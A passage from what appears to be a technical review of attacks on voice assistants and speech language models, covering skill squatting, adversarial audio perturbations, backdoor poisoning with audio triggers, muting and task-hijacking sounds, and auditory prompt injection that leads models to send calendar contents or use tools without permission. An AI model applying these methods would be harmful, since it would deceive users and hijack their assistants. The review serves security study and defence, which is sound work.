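The researchers summarise the results for synthetic speech as error rates of 30 per cent for Alexa and 9 per cent for Google Assistant. These figures match the second row, which counts names with at least one error. The assistants misrecognised a smaller share of individual commands, about 23 and 7 per cent respectively. The higher figures are more useful to an attacker looking for a vulnerable name, while the lower ones are closer to how often a user's request will go wrong, although the assistants made more errors with human speakers.

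Misrecognising a skill's name did not always make an assistant open the wrong skill. For each name that an assistant misrecognised every time, Zhang, Mi and colleagues created an attack skill named after the mistaken transcript, such as "intra Matic opener" for "entrematic opener" on Google Assistant. The attack skills opened in 28 of 45 cases across the two assistants and synthesisers. The researchers note that an assistant can often still find the right skill after a recognition error if no attack skill competes with it.

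Kumar and colleagues studied the same problem with single words. In recordings of 188 words by 60 Americans, they identified the words that Alexa usually misheard in the same way. They used half the speakers' recordings to derive 27 pairs of confusable skill names, such as "coal" and "call", and tested the pairs on the other half. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 pairs, but more than half the time for only 18. "Coal" opened Call every time, while "boil" never opened Boyle, although Alexa had transcribed it as "Boyle" in 94 per cent of the earlier trials. The researchers could not explain why.

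Some errors depended on the speaker's accent. When speakers from the Mid-Atlantic region asked for Fade, Feed opened 59 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for speakers overall. An attacker could therefore choose a name that mainly affects people from one region. Eight of the 11 words chosen for such attacks showed a statistically significant difference.

Both groups tested these confusable names in developer environments, so the results do not show how many people were misled in practice. But Zhang, Mi and colleagues also published a few harmless skills that imitated a popular one called "sleep sounds". In three weeks, 325 people used the imitation named "sleep sounds please", while 200 used a control skill with an unrelated name. The imitation received an average of 1.11 requests per user that it could not handle, compared with 0.56 for the control. Some of its users asked for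 sounds that only the popular skill offered, apparently without realising that they had reached the wrong one.

*Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) points out that the coloured light on an Echo shows the state of the device but not which skill is running. A malicious skill could also keep running after it appeared to have closed. In a survey of 156 owners by Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 78 per cent judged whether a skill had stopped mainly by a "goodbye" or by silence. The researchers built a skill that fell silent but could keep running on Alexa for at least 102 seconds, during which it would receive anything the assistant picked up.

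App-store reviewers could be confused too. When Hooda and colleagues submitted a skill with the spoken name "phit bit" for Amazon's approval, the reviewers at one point reported that it did not work, because their requests had opened the real Fitbit skill. On a later submission they reached the imitation and eventually approved it. The researchers never released the skill to the public.

### When the transcript is right

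Skill squatting can also work when the recogniser makes no mistake. Alexa and Google Assistant chose the skill whose name matched the longest part of the transcript. If an attacker registered "Capital One Please", a customer who said "open Capital One please" could reach the attacker's skill instead of the bank's. In a survey, 64 per cent of Echo owners and 55 per cent of Google Home owners said they might add "please" in this way.

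Zhang, Mi and colleagues tested longer names of this kind for ten skills on each assistant. On Alexa, adding "please" to the skill's name diverted the request all ten times. On Google Assistant, this failed all ten times, but names ending in "plese" succeeded every time. A customer's request could therefore reach the wrong company even when the WER was zero.

Speakers can also cause failures by getting a command wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues asked people to say the names and commands of 30 popular Alexa skills from memory. Of 312 usable recordings, 119 did not produce the intended result. One person asked "Elon Musk", instead of the skill "Elon", to turn on a car's climate control. Another asked for "Airport Security Wait for Line" instead of "Airport Security Line Wait Times".

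To separate recognition errors from later ones, the researchers had two people transcribe each failed recording. For the 109 recordings on which both transcribers agreed, they converted the text into clear synthetic speech, played it to an Echo and checked in Alexa's history that it had transcribed the words correctly. The request still failed in 84 cases, or 77 per cent. In most of the other 25, the speaker's accent had caused the original failure.

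The experiment shows that correct transcription was not enough for Alexa to work out what these people wanted. However, most of the transcripts accurately recorded commands that the speaker had got slightly wrong. A person might have guessed that "Elon Musk" meant "Elon", but it is less clear what an assistant should do when a user says "The Truth Bank Skill" and both that skill and "The True Bank Skill" exist, because a correction could send the user to the wrong bank.

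Zhang, Xu and colleagues then generated likely slips for 32,892 Alexa skills and tested a sample of 1,000 on a real device. They classed 715 as vulnerable, along with 59 of 200 sampled applications for Google Assistant. But a skill counted as vulnerable even if Alexa only replied that it could not find the skill requested. An attacker could register the mistaken name and exploit this, but until someone does, the user only has to try again. The 71.5 per cent therefore measures how often an opening for attack may exist. It is much less direct evidence of successful hijacking than the 2018 study's result, in which 28 of 45 attack skills opened.

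These rates all describe assistants from about 2017 to 2022. An assistant that uses a large language model to interpret requests does not have to choose the longest matching name, and it might well interpret "Elon Musk" as the user intended. The same flexibility could help an attacker, since the model may also interpret an imperfect adversarial command as the attacker intended. Some requests would remain ambiguous even with a perfect recogniser. For example, "Capital One" and "Capitol Won" sound the same, and Hooda and colleagues argue that an assistant needs information from outside the recording to determine which one the speaker wants.

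## Attacks on systems that produce meaning without a transcript

An end-to-end system converts speech such as "turn the kitchen lights off" directly into an intent, or into a French sentence if it is a translation system. An attacker therefore doesn't have to work out which wrong words will lead to the wrong action. But there is also no transcript to corrupt, and researchers often cite this as a reason to expect such systems to cope better with bad audio.

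### A direct path to the meaning

For a recording x, a targeted attack on an end-to-end intent model looks for a perturbation δ that makes the attacker's intent c′ more probable:

minimise −log P(c′ | x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

When a system predicts intent without producing a transcript, a white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the intent score with respect to the audio samples. In a two-stage system, the recogniser's choice of a single transcript blocks this gradient. A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the transcript, and therefore the intent, unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker has to target a transcript that should produce the desired intent, or use a differentiable approximation of the transcript choice.

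Systems that predict intent directly from speech can have far fewer possible outputs than speech recognizers. Fluent Speech Commands has 31 intents, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ different five-word sequences. An untargeted attack on the intent succeeds if any of the other 30 labels scores highest, and every success changes the predicted intent, whereas an attack on a transcript may change only a word like "the". A short list of outputs does not by itself make a model easy to attack, because a model that gives the same label to several wordings in many different voices has learned to ignore a lot of variation in sound and may ignore part of the perturbation too.

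A poisoning experiment suggests that an attacker may need to do less to control a label than to control a transcript. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) describes speech language models trained on poisoned data so that a particular sound, the trigger, would control their output. The trigger was as loud as the speech. Playing it once, at a random point in the recording, was enough to control the model's prediction of the speaker's gender, emotion or age. A single trigger did not work for transcription, so the researchers had to repeat it throughout the recording. This is probably because the attacker has to change only one label for the whole recording, but many words in a transcript.

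The missing transcript also makes an attack harder to investigate. The owner of a two-stage assistant can look at its history, see "turn the kitchen lights on", and realise that the assistant misheard. An end-to-end system may record only that it switched on the lights. However, Ghannay et al. (2021), in *Where are we in semantic concept extraction for Spoken Language Understanding?*, note that engineers usually train these systems to output the recognised words together with the semantic tags. Those words are weaker evidence than a separate recogniser's transcript because they come from the same model that the attacker has manipulated. An operator who keeps the audio can run it through another recogniser later, but by then the system has already acted on the attacker's command.

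### Does removing the transcript remove the errors?

The usual argument for end-to-end systems is that they avoid passing recognition errors from one model to the next. *Towards end-to-end spoken language understanding* (2018) attributes this problem to training the two models separately, so that neither can learn which recognition errors matter. As expected, intent accuracy on *Speech-MASSIVE* (2024), a multilingual collection of spoken requests, fell when a text model worked from Whisper's transcripts. The loss was especially noticeable in languages that Whisper transcribes less well, such as Arabic, Hungarian, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese.

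*End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) reports that, with little training data, an end-to-end model extracted the content of voice commands more accurately than a two-stage system. The end-to-end recogniser had a word error rate of 46.5 per cent, and the end-to-end understanding model got 32.1 per cent of the concepts wrong, but the correlation between the two kinds of error across recordings was only 0.26. Differences in word error rate accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in concept errors (0.26²), so a recording that was hard to transcribe was only slightly harder to understand.

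These results concern accidental errors and don't carry over easily to deliberate attacks. An end-to-end model still processes speech in stages, and its later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. Training can teach the later layers to compensate for common mistakes in the earlier ones, but ordinary training data contains no adversarial perturbations.

Even for ordinary noise, the evidence is mixed. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech language models with two-stage systems on recordings with background voices as loud as the speech. The strongest two-stage system lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task. The speech language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. *LibriSQA* (2023), a study of spoken question answering, found that the two-stage system did better in light noise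 and the end-to-end model did better in heavy noise. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) found that two-stage translators were the most reliable overall, but speech language models were more robust to noise.

Different recognisers may explain part of the disagreement. Billa's strongest two-stage system used Whisper-large-v3, while the one in *LibriSQA* used Whisper-tiny. If so, the quality of the part that first processes the sound matters more than whether the system writes a transcript.

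At least one paper, *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), tested an attack at the time of use. Attacking the pretrained encoder beneath an intent model reduced intent accuracy from 100 to 55.7 per cent, while random noise of about the same relative energy left it at 93.7 per cent. The attacker did not know what task the system performed, so an attack aimed at a particular intent might be more effective. The paper did not test a two-stage system, and comparisons of the two designs under the same attack are hard to find.

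The argument about error propagation is therefore a good reason to expect fewer accidental misunderstandings, at least when the alternative is a weak recogniser, but not to expect resistance to attack. The direct path from sound to meaning looks like a disadvantage against an attacker with full access, although nobody seems to have measured how large it is. An attacker without access may find these systems harder to attack, because perturbations developed on public recognisers may not transfer to a model trained for a different task.

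### Poisoning an intent model

In a 2024 study, Li Xinyuan and colleagues used a car horn to make an end-to-end system interpret "activate" commands as "deactivate". The model was a transducer that output a command's three slots instead of its words, and its error rate on clean audio was 0.27 per cent.

An attacker can plant such a trigger in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the horn to recordings of "activate" commands and changes their labels to "deactivate". The model quickly learns to link the horn with "deactivate", but anyone who checks one of these recordings will hear a request to turn the lights on and see the wrong label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the horn only to recordings already labeled "deactivate", without changing any labels, so a checker hears a correctly labeled command with some traffic in the background.

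Clean-label poisoning is harder because the model can learn to predict the label without using the horn. If the speaker clearly says "turn off the lights", the words are enough. Even so, poisoning 10 per cent of the training data made the model classify 99.8 per cent of the triggered "activate" commands as "deactivate".

The choice of recordings made a large difference. When the researchers poisoned recordings that a substitute model found hard to classify, the attack's success rate reached 99.3 per cent with only 1.5 per cent of the training data, which is fewer than 450 recordings in Fluent Speech Commands. In a hard recording the words are a less reliable guide to the label, so the model learns to rely more on the horn.

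The researchers also varied the strength of the trigger. A loud horn is easy for the model to learn but also easier for a checker to notice. A faint one may get lost among the other sounds in the recording, so the attacker might have to poison more data to achieve the same effect.

An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal a backdoor, because the test recordings do not contain the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) reports the same difficulty with emotion-recognition models. In most settings, the poisoned models were nearly as accurate on clean speech as unpoisoned ones, and accuracy dropped sharply only when the attacker poisoned an excessive share of the data. The trigger also had little effect on an unpoisoned model, so playing a suspicious sound to such a model would not reveal that it is a trigger.

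A developer might do better by looking for sounds that occur with only one label. If a tenth of the training recordings contain a car horn and all of those are labelled "deactivate", anyone who looks for such a pattern will find it easily. The pattern is less obvious when it appears in only 1.5 per cent of the data.

This attack would be harder to carry out on a two-stage system. The text model never receives the sound of the horn, so the attacker would have to use the poisoned recordings to train the recogniser to output different words when the horn sounds. Those words would then appear in the transcript.

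### Putting a chosen sentence into a translation

An attacker can also target a meaning in a speech translator, even though a translator has far more possible outputs than an intent model. Liu and colleagues attacked two kinds of end-to-end translator, with full access to both. NVIDIA's Canary has an encoder and a decoder that produces the translated text. Meta's Seamless also produces translated text, then uses the decoder's internal features to generate speech. Neither model has to transcribe the original speech first.

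The attacker chooses a sentence, such as "Are you insane?", and translates it into several languages. The search then looks for one perturbation that makes the model produce the sentence in all of them:

minimise Σ_l −log P(t_l | x + δ, l) over δ

Here l is the output language and t_l is the chosen sentence in that language. The researchers limited the perturbation's amplitude, usually to 0.1, and its frequencies to between 1 and 4 kilohertz. They tried five hostile sentences on 12 recordings, two in each of six languages, for 60 trials per output language.

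The table shows the number of successes out of 60 on the largest Seamless model. Each row lists the languages used to build the attack, and the other columns in that row show results for languages not used to build it.

| Languages used to build the attack | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 19 | 27 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 59 | 37 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
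| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 56 | 58 | 53 | 49 | 51 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 53 | 55 |

An attack built only in English often failed in other languages, but one built in four languages worked nearly as well in Italian and Spanish, which were not among the four. The average similarity between the output and the chosen sentence, where 1 means the same, rose from 0.31 to 0.70 for Italian and from 0.33 to 0.74 for Spanish.

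Liu and colleagues attribute this to a representation of meaning that is shared across languages in the model. No single string of words would produce the same insult in four languages, so the perturbation must move the sound towards the insult's meaning. The similarity of French, Italian and Spanish can't be the whole explanation, because adding Mandarin alone raised the Italian count from 14 to 34. But some of the gain may come from a longer search. The procedure stops early only when every chosen language gives the intended sentence, so an attack on four languages usually runs longer.

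### Judging a translation by its meaning

WER is a poor measure of success here, since "You should be ashamed of yourself" has a WER of 200 per cent against the target "Shame on you", despite their similar meaning. Liu and colleagues instead measured semantic similarity and estimated whether one sentence follows from the other. The second score should be better at detecting a reversed meaning.

The researchers had ChatGPT reword each chosen sentence six times and took the lowest semantic similarity score among the rewordings as the threshold for a successful attack. "Have you no shame?" has a semantic similarity of 0.56 to "Shame on you", compared with 0.05 for "The bus is running late today".

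This threshold can be lenient because it depends on the least similar of six rewordings. In one set of ten trials, which translated Italian speech into German and used a much quieter perturbation, five counted as successes although the average similarity over all ten was 0.23. Unless the failures had negative scores, the five successes averaged at most 0.47, below the score for "Have you no shame?". The success counts are therefore best read alongside the similarity scores.

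The attacker can also choose among wordings with a similar meaning. Liu and colleagues had Seamless translate each chosen sentence back and forth between languages and kept the version that came up most often. "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?", and "Shame on you" became "You should be ashamed". These wordings made the attack more successful, particularly in Italian and Spanish.

Even when an attack failed to produce its target, the original message was usually lost. In the English trials with a limit of 0.1, 8 of the 60 attacks failed to produce the insult, but the output's average similarity to what the speaker had said was only 0.03.

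The study's measurements give little support to its description of the perturbations as imperceptible. On PESQ, a measure of speech quality with a top score of about 4.5, the attacked recordings averaged 1.41 when perturbations were limited to 0.1. At a limit of 0.01 they averaged 2.37, but English successes fell from 52 to 32. Random noise of the same size scored slightly better at both limits. A victim would probably hear the noise but might attribute it to the microphone.

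Music avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to be quiet. The researchers used a music generator to create speech-free pieces that Seamless translated as the chosen sentence. These worked in 9 of 10 trials in English. Versions designed to survive playback succeeded in 25 to 47 of 60 trials when played through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone or phone, depending on the model, device and language. Each set of 60 trials used only six pieces of music, played repeatedly, so the results are less certain than they would be with 60 different pieces.

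### Other ways to break a translation

An attacker who only wants to make the translation useless can use an easier method, the "untranslation attack". *When Translators Refuse to Translate* introduces this attack, which makes the system output the speaker's words in their original language. It succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time with a perturbation limit of 0.001, a hundredth of the limit in the main tests by Liu and colleagues. Translation models already sometimes make this mistake, so the attack only has to make it more likely. A universal version works on unseen speech when the attacker adds it to the end of the recording. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes the reverse, a sound that makes Whisper translate speech it should transcribe.

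Scores based on meaning could miss the untranslation attack. The output may be a perfect record of what the speaker said, and a multilingual similarity model would give it a high score, but a listener who doesn't know the speaker's language can't understand it. A test for this attack must also check the language of the output.

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, attacked leading end-to-end speech translators by changing the words themselves instead of adding a sound. They altered word endings in ways that resemble non-native or dialect speech, such as "she walk" for "she walks", and found the translators highly vulnerable. A transcript would not necessarily help, because a good recogniser would write "she walk" and the text translator would still have to handle it.

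## Attacks on speech language models

A speech language model can be attacked in more ways than an intent model because it follows written instructions. A perturbation can damage the model's representation of what the speaker said, or it can leave that representation intact and change what the model does with it.

### One encoding for every task

Most of the studies below attack Qwen2-Audio, an open model whose speech encoder comes from Whisper large-v3. Qwen2-Audio's adapter merges the encoder's vectors in pairs, so the kitchen command becomes about 31 vectors. The language model, Qwen-7B, then receives these vectors together with the instruction.

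The encoder does not receive the instruction p, so for a perturbed recording x + δ it produces the same vectors Enc(x + δ) whether the user wants a transcript, a French translation or an answer to a question. Only the last step, P(y | Enc(x + δ), p), depends on p. If a perturbation makes the vectors for "off" resemble those for "on", the model will tend to write "on" in the transcript, use the French for "on" in the translation, and answer "on" when asked what the speaker wants. Some tasks may still succeed, because the language model may infer the right word from context in one task and not in another, and a question about which room the speaker mentioned doesn't depend on the perturbed word.

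*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on 13 speech language models that differ in how they pass audio to the language model. Nine use continuous vectors like Qwen2-Audio's, three replace each stretch of sound with an entry from a fixed list, and one combines the two methods. The attack aimed to make each model produce a response chosen by the attacker. Its average success rate was above 90 per cent on every model except SpeechGPT, where the rate ranged from 23 to 57 per cent depending on the response. SpeechGPT's list has only 1,000 entries, compared with more than 16,300 for the other two models of its type. Chen and colleagues suggest that a short list gives the attacker fewer ways to adjust the model's input.

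### Silencing the model

Ma and colleagues adapted the muting attack on Whisper to Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. The attack again uses a sound that triggers the end marker before the model has written anything. They developed it on 2,864 LibriSpeech recordings with the instruction "Transcribe the speech" and tested it on 2,939 others. The table shows the percentage of recordings for which each model produced no text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next piece of text at each step, while beam search keeps several partial outputs (five here) and compares them as they grow.

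| Length of the sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 seconds | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 seconds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.1 |

A 0.64-second sound had been enough to mute Whisper, but muting either of these larger models took a longer one. With beam search, the short sound still raised Qwen2-Audio's WER from 5.2 to 14.1 per cent.

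Granite-Speech seems much more resistant under beam search, but Ma and colleagues attribute this to a default setting that favours longer outputs, which can lead the search to choose a longer candidate over one that ends immediately. The 3.2-second sound still raised the WER from 3.3 to 58.4 per cent. Outputs averaged 16.2 words even though 46 per cent were empty, so the rest must have averaged about 30 words, compared with 17.8 without an attack. The model sometimes repeated phrases when the sound did not silence it completely. The 1.6-second sound produced fewer empty outputs but a higher WER, 69.4 per cent, so the share of empty outputs is a poor guide to transcript accuracy.

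The 3.2-second sound also silenced Qwen2-Audio when the instruction changed. On LibriSpeech, the model gave no output for 99.7 per cent of requests to translate into French and 97.0 per cent of requests to identify the speaker's gender. Results were similar on three other English collections, except that the rate for gender requests on TED talks was 85.2 per cent. Ma and colleagues overlook this exception when they report a rate of over 97 per cent for new instructions. The sound was less reliable in other languages, which they had not used to develop it. The model gave no output for 74.0 per cent of German recordings when asked to transcribe them and 58.7 per cent when asked to translate them.

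The model ends every kind of answer with the same marker, which may help explain why this attack carries over to other tasks. This can't be the full explanation, because Whisper also uses one end marker and the muting sound for its medium version often failed on translation.

In these tests the attacker could make the sound as loud as necessary. When its maximum amplitude was limited to 0.02, the sound still silenced 98.3 per cent of recordings, and with a limit of 0.005 it silenced 97.2 per cent. Ma and colleagues describe the limited sounds as effectively undetectable but report no listening test.

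They also developed sounds that silence only some speakers. They optimized each sound to produce an empty output for one group and a normal transcript for the other. One sound meant for women silenced 92.2 per cent of their recordings and 14.7 per cent of recordings of men. A sound meant for men silenced 71.2 per cent of their recordings and did not silence most recordings of women. Success depended on how the model classified the voice. Under the attack on women, outputs were longer for voices to which the model assigned a higher probability of being male.

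Sounds that select by language were more precise. One silenced 92.6 per cent of Chinese recordings and no English ones, but it also raised the WER for English from 5.6 to 14.9 per cent. A sound meant to silence French raised it to 19.0 per cent. Limiting the amplitude to 0.02 weakened selection by language much more than selection by gender. Two sounds that had each silenced 85.4 per cent of English recordings silenced only about 20 per cent under this limit, while the sound aimed at women still silenced 85.4 per cent of women's recordings.

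### The right words for the wrong task

In a second attack, Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French and developed a sound that made the model transcribe it in English instead. The table compares the output with the correct English transcript. The last three columns give the average probability, in per cent, that language-detection software assigned to each language.

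| Instruction | Attack | WER (%) | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | no | 5.2 | 96.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Translate into French | no | 89.2 | 17.5 | 80.8 | 0.2 |
| Translate into French | yes | 6.3 | 96.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Translate into Chinese | no | 66.4 | 32.0 | 0.1 | 63.0 |
| Translate into Chinese | yes | 6.4 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attack made the model transcribe the English speech instead of translating it into French. The model still recognised nearly every word, but its output was useless to someone who reads only French. A good French translation contains few of the English words, so it has a high WER against the English transcript. The attack therefore lowered the WER from 89.2 to 6.3 per cent, close to the 5.2 per cent that the model achieves when asked to transcribe. WER is the wrong measure for a translation, but an operator who used it to check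 whether the model was still recognising speech correctly would see an apparent improvement and no sign of an attack.

The sound worked just as well on requests for Chinese, although its developers had used only the French instruction. Even without an attack, the model seems to have answered in English about a sixth of the time when asked for French and a third of the time when asked for Chinese. The attacker only had to make an existing error much more common, as with the untranslation attack on dedicated translators.

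Ma and colleagues then tested the same kind of sound on a task that requires neither a transcript nor a translation. They asked the model to identify the speaker's gender and reply in English, French or Chinese. They compared two versions of the sound, one developed with the model's own transcripts and the other with human transcripts as targets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

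| Language requested for the answer | No attack | Developed on model transcripts | Developed on human transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7 | 90.7 | 60.8 |
| French | 91.7 | 91.5 | 55.6 |
| Chinese | 92.7 | 89.7 | 66.6 |

With the first version, the model still identified gender correctly but usually did not reply in French as requested. The average probability of French in its replies fell from 82.2 to 4.7 per cent, and that of Chinese fell from 87.0 to 42.4 per cent. With the second version, the model often transcribed the recording instead of answering, so the lower accuracy is partly due to missing answers rather than wrong ones.

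On the French translation request, the two versions had almost the same effect, with WERs of 6.3 and 7.2 per cent. A test on that task alone would not have shown that one of them also disrupted gender detection. Ma and colleagues suggest that the cleaner human transcripts tie the sound more closely to transcription. The model's own transcripts are closer to what it would write anyway, so the search may have to change less of its behaviour.

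### Attacking the encoder alone

To develop these sounds, the attacker needed access to the whole model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) assumed an attacker who has only the encoder. This is realistic in principle, since a company can combine a public encoder such as Whisper's with a language model it keeps secret.

The attacker first has a speech synthesiser say the target phrase and passes the recording x* through the encoder. The search then looks for one perturbation that makes other recordings produce nearly the same vectors:

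minimise Σ_j (1/L) Σ_t [1 − cos(Enc(x_j + δ)_t, Enc(x*)_t)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.02

Here x_j is the j-th recording, t indexes the encoder's L vectors, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the match is close enough, the language model receives almost the same input as it would if someone had spoken the phrase, and has no other record of the sound to check that input against.

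Ziv and colleagues used LibriSpeech to develop one perturbation for each of three phrases, then tested every perturbation on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. An attack succeeded if Qwen2-Audio's transcript matched the phrase exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted common misspellings such as "Quinn". The table gives success rates in per cent.

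| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service speech, three accents | 78.1 | 97.7 | 92.0 |
| LibriSpeech | 79.4 | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| One-second commands | 61.0 | 85.5 | 93.6 |
| Average | 72.8 | 92.6 | 91.5 |

Random noise with the same maximum amplitude never produced a target phrase. The attack therefore gives an attacker precise control over the transcript without access to the language model. It also used half as much memory as an attack on the full model and ran each search step 3.7 times faster, though the study does not compare the two attacks' success rates.

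Ziv and colleagues describe some of their results too broadly. They present the third phrase as a test of "behavioral hijacking", but the model only had to transcribe "I will delete your data". In theory, the same altered vectors should also mislead translation and question answering, since the language model would treat the false phrase as what the speaker said. They did not test this or try the perturbation on a second model with the same encoder. Success on a second model would be the best evidence that keeping the language model secret gives little protection.

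An attacker can also push the encoder's vectors away from their original values without choosing the new values. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) did this to Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, using background noise developed on 100 four-second recordings. They tested the noise on 2,000 other recordings, instructing the model to transcribe them, and compared it with random noise of similar strength.

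| Noise | Limit on each sample | WER (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 21 | 5.65 |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | 28 | 15.45 |
| Random | 0.1 | 21 | 17.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 55 | 62.75 |

These WERs compare the output with the model's own transcript of the clean recording, not with what the speaker said, so a change in presentation may count as an error. In one example, the model wrote "Transcript: 'Lectures.'" for the clean recording and just "Lectures." with random noise. Such changes may help explain why random noise gave a WER of 21 per cent at both strengths, and they make the difference between the two kinds of noise more useful than the WER for either alone.

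The success rate is based on perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the n pieces of text in its output. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every piece a probability of 1. An attack counted as successful if the perplexity exceeded that of 99 per cent of the clean recordings. Because perplexity measures uncertainty rather than accuracy, an attack that causes a wrong transcript with low perplexity counts as a failure, and one that raises perplexity above the threshold counts as a success even if the transcript is correct. Making the random noise louder tripled its success rate without changing the average WER.

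Sadasivan and colleagues also ran targeted tests with full access to the model. They gave it two or four seconds of adversarial sound, with no speech or written instruction, and counted a success when the output exactly matched a target such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". They tested three targets with two sound lengths and two amplitude limits, and the attack succeeded in all 12 settings on each of ten runs with different random sampling. The runs for each setting repeated the same sound, so they show that the result is stable but add little evidence about how many other phrases would work.

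The targeted sounds could also work when played from a laptop to an iPhone. A sound designed to withstand shifts in time, added noise and missing frequencies worked in all ten runs, while one made without this preparation never did. The model still produced "Hey Qwen" when instructed to ignore background noise.

### Chosen words and chosen actions

In these tests the model only had to output a command, which no assistant was connected to carry out. In the attack studied by Chen and colleagues, the attacker alters a recording, such as a meeting or a song, that someone else will give to the model, without seeing the user's instruction. They measured both how often the attacker's exact text appeared in the output and how often the model did what the attacker wanted. Average rates for the intended behaviour ranged from 79 to 96 per cent across six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing ordinary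 requests and using a tool without permission.

The two measures usually agreed, but counting exact matches could overstate or understate the attacker's success. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to read the user's calendar and email the contents. Voxtral-Mini produced the attacker's text in 89 per cent of trials but carried out both steps in only 59 per cent, often because it asked the user to confirm before sending. Two other models sometimes repeated a false statement and then corrected it in the same conversation. On a web-search task, Phi-4-Multimodal performed the intended search 91 per cent of the time but produced the exact text 89 per cent of the time.

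Chen and colleagues also report that sounds developed on open models made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take unauthorised actions. They treat attacks on safety refusals, which try to make a model comply with harmful requests, as a separate problem in which the attacker is normally the user.

### When the model hears every word

A model can recognise all the speech in a recording and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* without searching for a perturbation. They used a speech synthesiser to generate a voice repeating a wrong answer several times, then mixed it into the recording at about the same volume as the original sound or lower.

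The questions came from SAKURA, a multiple-choice test about animal sounds and about speakers' gender, emotion and language. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on the animal questions fell from about 75 to about 25 per cent. Qwen2.5-Omni, a later model from the makers of Qwen2-Audio, was slightly more robust but also lost a good deal of accuracy.

Suppose a dog barks in the recording and the inserted voice says "cat". The model can transcribe "cat" correctly, with a WER of zero, and still answer a question about the animal incorrectly because it treats the word as evidence. A model that failed to recognise the word would probably do better. Answering the question requires the model to assess whether the voice is a reliable source, which transcription does not.

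The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and another language model rated how closely that reasoning matched their reasoning for the original recording, on a scale from 1 to 5. On the animal questions, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 4.25 when the voice gave the correct answer and 3.04 when it gave a wrong one, so the inserted words affected the stated reasoning as well as the final choice. In a separate test on recordings that combined speech with other sounds, Mousavi and colleagues found that both models relied heavily on the speech.

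Some of the lost accuracy could come from the voice covering the animal sound. Testing a neutral word at the same loudness would help separate this effect from the effect of the word's meaning. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison on questions about videos. Random speech lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by less than half a point, while the most effective misleading speech lowered it by 38 points. This makes it likely that the meaning of the inserted words, rather than their loudness, also caused most of the drop in the animal test.

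*AnchorPrompt* (2026) notes that an added word may change the correct answer when a question concerns the content of the recording. For example, if the question is what a speaker said about cats, an inserted remark about cats is part of the content. The animal and gender questions avoid this problem because a spoken remark about the animal does not change which animal made the sound.

*Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) describes a related failure in which models accept false suggestions that a sound occurred. In one example, a speaker asks whether that was a car horn, but the recording contains none. Gemini 3 Pro describes the horn as if it were real and answers further questions about it. False suggestions succeeded more often in speech than in writing. For sounds chosen to fit the scene, Audio Flamingo 3 accepted 15.63 per cent of direct suggestions in text and 67.05 per cent in audio.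 For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rates were 28.32 and 94.57 per cent.

People would hear the voice in all these recordings, so the attacks fall outside the stricter definition of adversarial audio. They may still be practical, because someone who hears a voice say "cat" over a barking dog has no particular reason to suspect an attack. There may also be no listener if the software processes the recording automatically.

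### Replies that continue too long

An attacker can also prolong a model's reply while leaving its understanding mostly intact. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer speech with speech. Their search lowers the probability of the end marker throughout the reply, whereas the muting attack raises it at the first step. Their search also keeps the encoder's output close to that for the clean recording, to preserve the meaning of the question.

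The attacks used a separate perturbation for each of 100 recordings from each of two collections, computed with full access to the model. An attack succeeded if the reply reached the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, the units of text and sound that these models generate.

| Model | Tokens, clean audio | Tokens, random noise | Tokens, attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio | 198 | 206 | 942 | 87 |
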